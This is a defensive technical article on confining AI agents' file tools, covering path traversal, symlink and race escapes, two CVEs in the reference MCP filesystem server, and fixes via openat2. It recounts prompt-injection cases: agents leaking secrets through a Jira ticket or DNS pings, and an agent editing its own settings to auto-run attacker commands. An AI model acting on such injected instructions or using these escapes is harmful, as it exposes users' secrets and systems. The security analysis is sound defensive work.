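# Filesystem Plugins for AI Agents: Directory Jails with Separate Read and Write Access

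## How an agent reaches files, and how a path can leave its directory

A filesystem plugin gives an AI agent access to files. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a text file summarizing an event from recent emails. The model searches the mail, retrieves messages and writes the file, one tool call after another. A program called the harness runs the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results. A file tool is a function the agent can call on files, such as `read_file` or `write_file`, and a plugin is a package of file tools that someone configures and grants together.

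Many plugins have a jail, a directory tree that their operations must never leave. The root directory here means the top of that tree, not the system's own "/". A plugin can also be read-only, able to return file contents but not change anything, or write-only, able to store contents but not return any. Whether these limits hold depends mostly on a short piece of code that runs after the model produces text and before the operating system opens a file.

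### From the model's text to an open file

Some harnesses contain their own file tools. Others get them from an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to an agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange. The harness asks the server for its tools and receives a name, a description and an argument schema for each. When the model wants a file, it emits the name of a tool and the arguments, and the harness sends the server a request like this one, which leaves out the metadata that every request also carries:

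```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "in/data.csv" }
  }
}
```

On a local machine, this is one line of text sent between two processes. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the harness launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The server's function takes the string `in/data.csv`, joins it to its root directory, say `/srv/job`, and asks the operating system to open `/srv/job/in/data.csv`. The kernel then checks whether the user account running the process may read that file. The account normally belongs to the person who started the harness, so the kernel allows the read, and it would also allow the process to read that person's SSH keys. The root directory does not affect this check. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang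 and colleagues, 2026), a study of file access in MCP servers, reports that in the typical local deployment the server runs with all of the user's file permissions, and the client's approval prompt does not limit which paths the server process can open.

The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, but it doesn't prescribe how. Clients can also send servers a list of "roots", which resembles a jail, but Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes the list as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecates roots in favour of passing directories as tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration. According to *Provide roots*, a page of MCP's developer documentation, the official software kit never enforces the list on either the client or the server. A harness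 can therefore show the user one project folder as the root while the server behind it can open any file the user can.

The specification also recommends that the client show a tool call's arguments before sending them, and that a person be able to deny the call. This helps a person catch a request for `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, but it helps much less when a harmless-looking path leads to a sensitive file, because the prompt shows only the path.

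### Why the path is untrusted

The model picks the path, and it can make mistakes, such as guessing at a directory name or reusing a path from another project. A worse problem is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the code editor Cursor that hid instructions in a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker. Cursor read the ticket and leaked secrets from the repository, or even personal files such as cloud credentials from the user's machine. The attack required the developer to have switched off confirmation prompts, and simple changes of wording got it past the model's safety training.

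That last detail is why the limit should be in code. A model refuses forbidden paths only with some probability, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which a monitor that is 99% reliable fails to deny access. One defence they propose for the Cursor case is restricting the agent to the directories it is working on, with the caveat that the right set may change with the task.

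Refusals also go back to the model. The Model Context Protocol specification has servers report a bad argument as a tool execution error, and recommends that clients pass the error on so that the model can correct itself. A model that mistakenly asks for `/data.csv` can then read the refusal and try `in/data.csv`. A model following injected instructions can also retry, so the check has to hold for every string, not only the likely ones.

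### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the server's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with an account of a compiler at Tymshare, a timesharing company. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so its maintainers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

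Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse SYSX, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need an update with every new file. He thought the underlying fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write.

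A file server for an agent runs with the user's rights over the whole disk, but it takes file names from a model that should be limited to one directory. This is easier to handle than the Tymshare case in one respect, because the user names the permitted directory in advance, so "inside `/srv/job`" is at least a coherent rule. But the server's own code has to apply that rule on every call.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix call `open()`. The caller names a file but presents no credential, and the account's rights determine whether the call succeeds. The alternative is a capability, a grant that names a resource and carries the right to use it in a stated way. With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would have held one for the statistics file and received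 another from the user for the debugging output. It would not have written to the billing file, because the user would have passed it a capability instead of a file name.

A successful Unix `open()` returns a file descriptor, a reference to one open file, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly a capability. A directory handle is an open reference to a directory, and a program can open other files relative to it. A path, by contrast, is only a name that anybody can type. Capabilities do not remove every difficulty with names, though. In the mailing-list thread *String processing errors*, Shapiro (2026) grants that every step of a Unix path lookup involves ambient authority, but argues that an attacker who can make an existing name point somewhere else can cause almost all of the same problems.

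### Effects, and the rule a jail must satisfy

Huang and colleagues supply the notation for stating the rule exactly. Let *t* be a tool and *a* the arguments of one call. The call has a set of effects

E(t, a) ⊆ F × {read, write}

where F is the set of filesystem targets "resolved at access time". For the request above, the set contains a single pair, (`/srv/job/in/data.csv`, read). A tool that replaces one word in a file usually produces two pairs, because it has to read the old text before it can write the new. The words about access time matter a good deal, since they tie the effect to the file that the kernel really opened, whatever the path looked like.

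Reach(t) is the union of E(t, a) over all arguments that an attacker can steer. Against it, Huang and colleagues set B, the pairs that the tool's description and its deployment justify. When Reach(t) contains a pair outside B, they speak of filesystem capability laundering. A jail is the opposite condition, for every tool in the plugin:

Reach(t) ⊆ B

Models also make mistakes without an attacker, so it is safer to compute Reach over every argument the model could emit. If T is the set of files under the root directory, an ordinary jail grants T × {read, write}, a read-only plugin grants T × {read}, and a write-only plugin grants T × {write}. Using separate plugins for reading and writing lets the two rights cover different trees, such as reading in `/srv/job/in` and writing in `/srv/job/out`, which a single root directory with both rights cannot do.

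### Six ways out of /srv/job

Suppose the disk holds this tree:

```
/srv/
  job/                      the root directory
    in/data.csv
    out/
    latest -> /srv/keys     a symlink
    copy.txt                a hard link to /srv/keys/token
  job-old/report.txt
  keys/token
```

The owner wants the plugin to reach only `job`. Path traversal means giving a program a path that makes it open a file outside the intended directory. The simplest form uses `..`, the name for the parent directory. If a tool only joins the path it receives to `/srv/job`, then `../keys/token` becomes `/srv/job/../keys/token`, and the kernel opens `/srv/keys/token`. Banning `..` would stop this, but it would also reject `in/../in/data.csv`, which stays inside `job`.

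An absolute path can leave the directory without using `..`. Python's `os.path.join`, for example, discards the jail's root directory when the second argument begins with a slash, so given `/srv/keys/token` it returns that path unchanged, and the tool opens the file.

A more careful tool first resolves any `..` in the path, then runs a containment check, which tests whether the path lies inside the root directory. If the check only tests whether the string begins with `/srv/job`, it can let through a path in a sibling directory. For example, `../job-old/report.txt` resolves to `/srv/job-old/report.txt`, which also begins with `/srv/job`. To prevent this, the comparison has to include the slash after `job`. The reference MCP filesystem server once had this flaw, as well as a symlink flaw.

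A symlink is a file that contains a path, which the system follows in its place. If `latest` is a symlink to `/srv/keys`, the path `latest/token` contains no ".." and appears to be inside the root directory, but the kernel opens `/srv/keys/token`. Symlinks also change where ".." leads. Shortened as text, `latest/../job-old/report.txt` becomes `job-old/report.txt`, which is inside the root directory. A Unix kernel instead follows `latest` to `/srv/keys`, goes up to `/srv`, and opens `/srv/job-old/report.txt`, which is in a sibling directory. A tool that checks the shortened path and then opens the original therefore checks a different file from the one it opens.

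The usual defense is to check the canonical path, the absolute path that remains after resolving every ".." and symlink. This check doesn't catch hard links, because a hard link is a second directory entry for the same file and has no target path to resolve. If `/srv/job/copy.txt` is a hard link to `/srv/keys/token`, its canonical path is still inside `/srv/job`, but a tool that overwrites it in place also changes `/srv/keys/token`. The filesystem records how many names a file has, which can be grounds for suspicion but doesn't show where the other names are.

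A path can pass a correct check and still lead outside the root directory by the time the tool uses it. This is a check-to-use race, which security literature calls TOCTOU (time of check to time of use). For example, the tool resolves `out/token`, finds it inside the root directory and approves a write. Before the tool opens the file, another process replaces `out` with a symlink to `/srv/keys`, so the tool writes to `/srv/keys/token` instead.

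A program can catch only half of this list by examining the text of the path. Comparing strings is enough to catch "..", absolute paths and the sibling directory, provided no symlink changes what ".." means. Go's `IsLocal` function, for example, rejects escapes through "..", absolute paths, empty paths and, on Windows, reserved device names such as `COM1`. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, recommends it for nearly every program that accepts paths from outside. To find a symlink or a hard link, the program has to check the disk. Even that check can't catch the race, because the path is still safe when the check runs.

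Neil says that checking a path's text can be enough when the attacker has no access to the local filesystem, but not otherwise. He mentions archives as a way in, where a program unpacks a symlink from a tar or zip file and then unpacks a second file through it. A text check is often not enough for agents, because they clone repositories, which may contain symlinks, and many have a shell tool that can create links while a file tool is running. A text check alone is defensible in the narrow case of a read-only plugin over a tree that has no links in it and that nobody else can change.

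### What reading and writing each put at risk

Reading puts secrets at risk. It leaves the disk unchanged but puts a file's contents in the model's context, and any tool that reaches the outside can then send them out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that needed both a file read and a network command. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read API keys from a `.env` file, then run `ping` with the keys inside the host name, so that the DNS lookup sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but `ping` was on its list of commands to run without asking. A jail might not have prevented the read, because a `.env` file is commonly in the project directory itself. Reading is also risky when no secrets are involved, because each file the agent reads may contain another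 prompt injection.

Write access puts files, and whatever depends on them, at risk. In Hardy's example, the billing records were lost even though no information leaked. A write can also expand what an agent can do. Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp could edit its own `settings.json`, and an injected prompt caused it to either add malicious commands to the list of those that ran automatically or add an attacker's server to the configuration. Either change led to the attacker's code running on the developer's machine.

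A harmful write also doesn't have to return anything to the model, so a test that only checks the tool's responses for leaked text can miss the flaw. Huang and colleagues tested a server called mcp-architect, which joined a project identifier from the caller to its storage directory without checking that the resulting path stayed inside. They got it to write a marker file outside that directory. When they repeated the call in a sandbox, where the operating system enforces limits on the whole process, the system refused the write.

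The two risks combine when one tool writes a file that another later reads. Huang and colleagues note that attacker-controlled content can carry a capability from one tool to the other, even though each tool respects its boundary when tested alone. Splitting the rights between two plugins does not prevent this if both can reach the same file.

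## The reference MCP filesystem server and its two escapes

Anthropic maintains a filesystem server as a reference implementation for MCP, and the server's jail depends entirely on a containment check in its own code. The user puts one or more root directories, which the server calls allowed directories, into the harness's configuration. The harness then passes them as arguments when it launches the server:

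```
npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /private/tmp/allow_dir
```

The startup code, which Glama's catalogue of MCP servers reproduces in *index.ts*, makes each directory path absolute and resolves any symlinks in it. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a symlink to `/private/tmp`. If the server stored `/tmp/allow_dir` unresolved, it would never match the canonical path of a file in that directory, which starts with `/private/tmp/allow_dir`.

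Ten of the server's fourteen tools read files, list directories, search for names or report metadata. The other four, `write_file`, `edit_file`, `create_directory` and `move_file`, change the disk. No tool deletes a file or creates a symlink, but `write_file` overwrites existing files without warning, and `move_file` may too. According to its description, `move_file` fails if the destination exists, but the handler only calls Node.js's `rename`, which replaces an existing file on Unix.

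Every tool that takes a path passes it to one function, `validatePath`, which either throws an error or returns the path the tool should open. Sharing one function is good design because a single repair reaches thirteen tools at once, but a mistake in it also affects all thirteen.

### The old validatePath

Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, an account of two flaws in the server, prints the function as it stood before July 2025. The version below has shorter names and error handling, but the same logic:

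```ts
async function validatePath(requested) {
  const abs = path.resolve(expandHome(requested));          // 1
  if (!allowed.some(d => abs.startsWith(d))) deny();        // 2
  try {
    const real = await fs.realpath(abs);                    // 3
    if (!allowed.some(d => real.startsWith(d))) deny();     // 4
    return real;                                            // 5
  } catch {
    const parent = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(abs));    // 6
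    if (!allowed.some(d => parent.startsWith(d))) deny();   // 7
    return abs;                                             // 8
  }
}
```

Here `deny()` throws an error. Line 1 replaces a leading `~` with the user's home directory, makes the path absolute and removes any ".." by editing the path's text. The server resolves relative paths from its working directory, not from the root directory, so a request for `in/data.csv` fails if the harness launched the server elsewhere. In *fix*, a pull request still open in February 2026, olaservo (2025) proposed trying each allowed directory instead. The existing behaviour is inconvenient but errs towards refusing access.

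Line 2 compares the resulting text with each allowed directory. Line 3 gets the canonical path from the operating system, and line 4 repeats the comparison with that path. If both comparisons succeed, line 5 returns the canonical path, and the tool opens that path instead of the string the model sent. This avoids one of the traps in the `/srv/job` example, where a tool checks a path with ".." removed and then opens the original.

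Lines 6 to 8 handle new files. When the model calls `write_file` to create `report.txt`, the file doesn't exist yet, so `realpath` fails and execution jumps to the `catch` block. The function then checks the directory that will hold the file and returns the absolute path. Any containment check for a tool that creates files needs something like this, and the more serious of the two flaws was here.

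### The prefix flaw, CVE-2025-53110

The `startsWith` comparison has the same flaw that admits `/srv/job-old` to a jail at `/srv/job`. If the user has allowed only `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the path `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` passes every comparison in the function. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-53110.

Beber demonstrated it in Claude Desktop with two prompts. One asked for the allowed directories, which the server has a tool to list, and the other asked Claude to list the sibling directory. Reading and writing there also worked.

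The attack requires a sibling directory whose name begins with the allowed directory's name, as the names of backups and old copies often do. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a blog post by someone who found the flaw independently, gives the example of a user who allows `/mnt/finance/data` and thereby also exposes `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. A model searching for last year's figures could open the archive even without an attacker.

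In one of Beber's tests, Claude noticed that the directory it had just accessed wasn't on the allowed list and suggested that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already returned the contents.

### The symlink flaw, CVE-2025-53109

Beber's second demonstration used a symlink at `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil/test` that pointed to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may run commands as an administrator. The link's own path passes line 2 because of the prefix flaw. Line 3 resolves the link to `/etc/sudoers`, and line 4 correctly throws an error.

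The function then catches that error itself. In JavaScript, a `catch` block receives every error thrown in its `try` block, so the block that handles a "no such file" error from line 3 also handles the refusal from line 4. The code treats the link as a file that doesn't exist yet. Line 6 resolves the parent, `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil`, line 7 accepts it, and line 8 returns the link's unresolved path. When the tool opens that path, the kernel follows the link to `/etc/sudoers`.

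Beber describes the result as access to the whole filesystem. This is true, but an attacker needs a separate link for each file because the link has to be the last part of the path. If `allow_dir/keys` links to `/srv/keys`, a request to list `allow_dir/keys` succeeds, but a request for `allow_dir/keys/token` fails because the parent of `token` resolves to a directory outside the jail.

Someone also has to place the link, since none of the server's tools can do it. In Beber's test, a local account called `weak_user` created the sibling directory and the link, while Claude ran on behalf of a more privileged user. The server was a confused deputy between the two accounts. An attacker with write access to the allowed directory could have put the link there without needing the prefix flaw. For a coding agent, a cloned repository can supply the link, so the attack doesn't require a second account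 on the machine.

Writing through a link can lead to code execution. macOS runs programs described by `.plist` files in a user's `LaunchAgents` directory when that user logs in. Beber pointed a link at a file in that directory, had Claude write a launch description through it, and Calculator opened at the next login.

That attack may have taken a different route through the function. Beber describes creating a new `.plist` file, which would mean the link was dangling (its target did not exist). `realpath` would then have failed at line 3, and line 4 would never have run. Making the refusal on line 4 final would therefore not have been enough, because this code handles a dangling link the same way as a new file.

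### Dates, scores and version numbers

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July. Embrace The Red also reported the prefix flaw on 1 June, learned that Anthropic was already tracking it, and later noticed that the fix was part of a rewrite of large parts of the server. Three months was a long time to fix the prefix flaw, which came from a missing slash, but no attacks seem to have come to light. An assessment of that flaw by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 2 July, records no exploitation (GCVE, 2025).

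Severity scores for the two flaws vary by source. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates the prefix flaw 7.3 out of 10 (high) under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives the symlink flaw the same score under the same version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates the prefix flaw 9.6 (critical) under version 3.1. PyPI's *fsguard-mcp*, the page of a competing package, cites 8.4 for the symlink flaw.

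Some of the gap comes from differences between versions of the scoring system. Version 4.0 has a separate entry for conditions that must hold before an attack can work, and the project's own advisory, *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (dsp-ant, 2025), marks such conditions as present. Version 3.1 counts them as part of attack complexity, which GitLab rates as low. The lower score seems more accurate, since one flaw needs a sibling with the right name and the other needs a link. Both ratings assume an attacker on the network with no privileges, which fits an injected prompt better than it fits Beber's `weak_user`.

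Sources disagree on which release first contained the fix. The project's advisory lists 0.6.3 as patched but recommends 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. INCIBE and OSV also give 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01, while GitLab lists only 2025.7.1. All four sources treat 2025.7.1 and later as fixed.

### The repair, and the race it leaves

A stricter comparison is enough to fix the prefix flaw. quocnam1's pull request about Windows network shares, *Fix UNC path validation*, shows the repaired server comparing paths against the allowed directory plus `path.sep`, the system's separator. It also shows how a stricter check can reject permitted files. If the user allows `\\server\share\` with its trailing backslash, the code adds a second one, and no file in the share can match.

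For the symlink flaw, a refusal has to end the call, and the new-file branch should run only when the operating system reports that the file is missing (`ENOENT` in Node.js). A dangling link still produces `ENOENT`, so the function that writes the file needs a defence of its own. The repaired server has one, which Glama's *write_file* reproduces. It works in two steps:

1. The server tries to create the file with the flag `wx`, which means "create, and fail if the name exists". A symlink counts as an existing name even when its target is missing.
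2. If the name exists, the server writes the content to a temporary file in the same directory, with 16 random bytes in its name, and renames that file over the original. A rename replaces the directory entry and does not follow a link.

Suppose `out/agent.plist` is a dangling link to the `LaunchAgents` directory. If `validatePath` treats it as a new file and returns its path, the first step fails because the link exists, and the second replaces the link with an ordinary file. The content ends up in `out`, where the user expected it.

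The rename also solves the hard-link problem for writes, but not for reads. In the `/srv/job` example, a write to `copy.txt` now replaces it with a new file and leaves `/srv/keys/token` unchanged. Reading `copy.txt` before that write still returns the token.

A small drawback of this method is that the replacement is a new file with default permissions. A script can lose its executable flag, and a file that only its owner could read may become readable to other accounts. A plugin that uses this method should also copy the old file's permissions to the new one.

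None of this closes the check-to-use race. In Glama's *read_text_file*, the handler gets a path string from `validatePath` and passes it to `readFile`, which looks the path up again, so a symlink that another process swaps in between the two steps still redirects the read. Writes are better protected, but only in the last part of the path. Both `wx` and `rename` follow links in the directories leading up to the file, so swapping `out` for a link, as in the earlier example, still redirects the write.

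The window is short, but a process that can change the directory tree, such as a build script the agent starts, can keep trying. The helper in MCP's official Python SDK has the same gap. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* recommends calling `safe_join`, which raises an error if the resolved path leaves the base directory, and then reading the path it returns. `openat2` and Go's `os.Root` close the gap by resolving and opening the file in one step.

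### Every entry needs the check

A tool that walks a directory tree opens many files in one call. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, E(t, a) then contains a pair for every file the tool touches, although the model supplied only one path. Checking that path doesn't establish whether the tool should have access to the other files.

*iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a report posted to the oss-security mailing list on 10 September, concerns a text-file server that is meant to allow access only to configured directories. Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, built the server and sent it requests over standard input. The test tree contained a link from inside an allowed directory to a directory outside it.

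A direct read of `mount/link/secret.txt` failed with the error `SYMLINK_ESCAPE`, so the server had a working symlink check. But a search for "SECRET" from the top of the tree returned the text of the same file. The search function checked only its starting path, then listed each directory and called `fs.stat` on the entries. `fs.stat` follows symlinks, so the linked directory looked like an ordinary one, and the search went into it. The directory listing in the server's read tool has the same fault.

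Eve notified the maintainer on 9 September and had received no reply when the report came out the next day, but a day is little time to respond. The report withholds the full reproduction for up to 90 days, so for now the claim rests on Eve's word, though the mechanism is specific and plausible. As with the reference server, someone must first place a link in the tree. The project isn't on npm, which limits how many people the flaw affects.

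Eve concludes that a tool should resolve every entry during the walk and check that it is inside the root directory. According to the report, the reference server does this in its recursive tools, as do two other servers that Eve examined. The source of `directory_tree` is consistent with this, since it calls `validatePath` on each directory before listing it. The tool also relies on the entry types in the directory listing, which identify symlinks, so it shows a linked directory as a file and doesn't enter it.

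In the version of the source that Glama reproduces, the reference server's `list_directory_with_sizes` tool appears to break the rule. It validates the directory and then calls `fs.stat` on each entry without a further check. If an entry is a link to a file outside the jail, the listing will probably show that file's size. This leaks far less than the search tool did, but a read-only plugin still has to apply the rule to metadata as well as contents, unless its owner has decided that file sizes don't matter.

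### Using the server for reading only

The reference server has no read-only setting. Each command-line argument names an allowed directory, and all fourteen tools work in every one.

Instead, the server attaches labels called annotations to its tools. `read_text_file` has `readOnlyHint: true`, while `write_file` has `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: true`. According to the project's documentation, as Glama reproduces it, the annotations are meant to let clients distinguish read-only tools from those that can write. A harness might use them to approve reads automatically and ask the user about everything else, or to hide the writing tools from the model.

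The annotations have no effect inside the server, so `write_file` will write for any client that calls it. The server's author also sets the annotations, and a careless or malicious author can mark a writing tool as read-only. To use this server as a read-only plugin, a harness should allow specific tools by name and refuse calls to the rest, not merely leave them out of the list it shows the model.

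The user can run the server in a container to set a limit that doesn't depend on the harness. Archestra's *Filesystem* lists a Docker configuration that mounts one directory normally and another with the flag `ro`, for read-only. The model still has the `write_file` tool, but the operating system blocks writes to the second directory even if `validatePath` allows them. This gives the directories different rights, but no mount flag makes a directory writable and unreadable.

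A plugin with only the four writing tools would not be write-only either. `edit_file` returns a git-style diff, which normally includes the lines around a change, so a caller who knows one line of a file can read the lines near it. With the `dryRun` option, it returns the diff without changing the file, so a caller can use it just to read.

### Roots in this server

The protocol treats roots as guidance, but this server enforces them. According to the catalogue Playbooks, the server requests the list of roots on startup from a client that supports them, then replaces all of its allowed directories with that list. It does the same whenever the client reports a change. `validatePath` then checks paths against the new list.

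The replacement can widen the jail as well as narrow it. If a user launches the server with `/srv/job` and connects a harness that sends the home directory as its root, the server allows the home directory and ignores `/srv/job`. `list_allowed_directories` shows which directories the server currently allows, so it is worth calling after connecting a new client.

The specification's wording has moved away from this use. In the November 2025 revision, roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped that wording in its July revision. Servers should still check paths against the list of roots, but this is only a recommendation, so a server that ignores roots can still conform.

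The July revision also stops a server from sending a request for roots on its own initiative. The server must instead answer a tool call with a result that requests more input, and the client then repeats the call with the list of roots attached, according to the Model Context Protocol change log (2026). The revision also removes the notification that a client's roots have changed, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. A server that follows the revision therefore receives a narrower list only when it next requests one.

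In the proposal to deprecate roots, the Model Context Protocol maintainers give as one reason that few clients implement them. Roots will stay in the specification until at least July 2027. Of the three replacements the specification suggests, only server configuration works as a jail. The other two, tool parameters and resource addresses, can pass a directory to the server, but the model fills in the parameters of a tool call, and an injected prompt can change the values it enters.

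## Confining a path with openat2 and Go's os.Root

The repaired reference server still resolves a path in one step and opens it in another. Suppose the root directory is `/srv/job` and the model asks for `a/b`, an ordinary file in an ordinary directory. A build script that the agent started is working in the same tree:

```
time   file tool                             build script
 1     resolves /srv/job/a/b,
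       finds it inside /srv/job, approves
 2                                           renames a to a.old,

creates symlink a -> /srv/keys
 3     opens /srv/job/a/b;
       the kernel follows a
       and opens /srv/keys/b
```

The check at time 1 was correct. The attack works only if the outside directory contains a file called `b`, but the script can choose that name to match a target file.

The script also doesn't need good timing. Linux can exchange two names in a single call, so the script can keep swapping `a` and the link while the model repeats its request. If one request in a hundred falls into the gap, 300 requests have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

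### Why no earlier check is enough

The check resolves the path in the directory tree at time 1, but the open resolves it again at time 3, when the same path may lead to a different file. A second check just before the open shortens the gap, but the script can still change the tree in between.

*Securing Path Resolution*, a set of slides by Sarai, the developer behind the Linux call `openat2`, describes the usual fixes for a program that opens `/foo/bar/shadow`. If `shadow` might be a symlink, the program can pass the flag `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the open fail when the last part of the path is a symlink. The flag ignores symlinks earlier in the path, so if `bar` might be one, the program has to sanitise the path first. Sanitising doesn't help if someone replaces `bar` with a symlink during the lookup.

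A program can instead open a file first and then check its location. On Linux, it can look up the location through `/proc/self/fd` and close the file if it lies outside the root directory. This is reasonable for reading ordinary files but too late for writing, because the open call may already have created or emptied a file outside the root.

An attacker can also escape the jail without symlinks. Neil describes a race in which an attacker moves a directory while the kernel is partway through a path containing `..`. Take the path `a/b/../../keys/token`, where `b` is now a directory. As text it shortens to `keys/token`, which is inside the jail. Suppose the kernel has just entered `b` when another process moves `b` up to `/srv/job/b`. The first `..` now leads to `/srv/job`, the second leads to `/srv`, and the kernel opens `/srv/keys/token`, outside the jail.

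In a talk reported by LWN, Jeremy Allison called pathnames "unusable on POSIX, completely". POSIX is the standard that Unix-like systems follow. His claim is too strong for a program working in a directory that nobody else can change, but others can usually change an agent's project directory.

### Opening relative to a handle

To fix this, the plugin opens `/srv/job` once, when it starts, and then uses the directory handle instead of the directory's name. The handle refers to the directory itself, so it stays valid even if someone renames the directory or puts a symlink in its place.

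The plugin then resolves a path one component at a time, using `O_NOFOLLOW` for each open. For `a/b`, it opens `a` relative to the root handle, then opens `b` relative to the handle for `a`. If the build script replaces `a` with a link before the plugin opens it, the open fails. If the script replaces `a` afterwards, the plugin still holds a handle to the original directory, now called `a.old`, and opens the original `b`. The script can still control which of these happens, but the plugin doesn't open `/srv/keys/b` in either case.

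A plugin that allows some links must also read each link's target, work through the target's components in the same way, and treat `..` as a return to a handle it already holds, with an error if that would go above the root. Sarai (2026), in *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, calls this kind of lookup "very finicky".

### The openat2 call

On Linux the kernel can do the whole job. Corbet (2019), in *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()*, dates attempts at a safer `open()` back to at least 2014, when a patch tried to add a flag called `O_BENEATH`. Sarai concluded that the problem needed a new system call, and `openat2` arrived in Linux 5.6. A file tool could use it like this:

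```c
int root = open("/srv/job", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY);   /* once */

struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDONLY,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, root, "a/b", &how, sizeof(how));
```

The last line resolves the path and opens the file in a single call, and the tool then reads from `fd` without using the path again. The code calls `openat2` through `syscall` because glibc, the usual C library on Linux, has no wrapper for it.

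Adding confinement flags to the older `openat` would have been unsafe because that call ignores flag bits it doesn't recognise. If a program had requested confinement on an old kernel, the kernel would have opened the file without confinement and without warning. `openat2` returns an error for any unknown flag, according to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*.

The `resolve` field applies to every component of the path. The main flags are:

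- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the lookup leaves the directory that the handle refers to. It rejects all absolute paths and absolute symlinks, including those that point back inside.
- `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the handle as "/" for this one call. An absolute path or absolute symlink starts from the handle, and `..` at the top stays at the top.
- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects a symlink anywhere in the path, whereas `O_NOFOLLOW` only concerns the last component. It doesn't confine anything by itself, since `/etc/passwd` and `../keys/token` need not contain a link.
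- `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` rejects magic links, which are entries such as `/proc/self/exe` and those in `/proc/self/fd`. They look like symlinks, but the kernel jumps straight to the object they stand for, which may be outside a container.
- `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` rejects a path that crosses a mount point, where another filesystem or another part of the same one joins the tree. The patch description on LWN counts crossings upwards, downwards and through absolute links.

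`RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently block magic links too, but the manual page warns that this may change and advises callers to set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly.

The table shows five paths in the `/srv/job` tree from the first section, where `latest` is a symlink to `/srv/keys` and `copy.txt` is a hard link to `/srv/keys/token`.

| Path | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
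|---|---|---|
| `in/../in/data.csv` | opens `/srv/job/in/data.csv` | opens `/srv/job/in/data.csv` |
| `../keys/token` | fails with `EXDEV` | looks for `/srv/job/keys/token`, fails with `ENOENT` |
| `/in/data.csv` | fails with `EXDEV` | opens `/srv/job/in/data.csv` |
| `latest/token` | fails with `EXDEV` | looks for `/srv/job/srv/keys/token`, fails with `ENOENT` |
| `copy.txt` | opens the file, which holds the token | opens the file, which holds the token |

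`EXDEV` indicates an attempted escape, and `ENOENT` indicates a missing file. For an agent's file tools, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually the better choice because the plugin can turn `EXDEV` into a clear refusal, and the model can then correct its path. With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, a request to create `../report.txt` puts the file in `/srv/job` instead of one level higher, and the model gets no error. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits container images, where absolute links are meant to resolve from the image's root.

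In the moved-directory race, the kernel returns another error, `EAGAIN`, when it can't verify that a `..` stayed inside the directory. The cause may be an attack or a harmless move at the wrong moment. The caller may retry, and a plugin should do so a few times before refusing the request.

*[PATCH v17 00/13] open* (2019), a late version of the patches, added a final kernel check that the result of the lookup is under the root. It describes the check as a last line of defence against bugs in the lookup code. Unlike the file tool's check at time 1, this one runs on the object the kernel has already found.

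FreeBSD 13 introduced `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which the manual page describes as functionally equivalent to the Linux flag. FreeBSD's original flag, `O_BENEATH`, had a bug that made it ineffective as a security measure.

### Creating, renaming and deleting

`openat2` only opens files. To create a directory or rename a file safely, a program first opens the parent directory with `openat2`, then calls a function such as `mkdirat` or `renameat` with that handle and a single name. In his January 2026 talk *path safety in the trenches*, Sarai explains that this is safe for `mkdirat` because the call doesn't follow a link in the last component, and a name with no slashes has no other components.

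The reference server's method for writing, a temporary file and then a rename, becomes safe against swapped directories when it uses a parent handle:

```c
how.flags = O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY;
int dir = syscall(SYS_openat2, root, "out", &how, sizeof(how));

int tmp = openat(dir, ".tmp-9f3c", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_EXCL, 0600);
/* write the content to tmp, then: */
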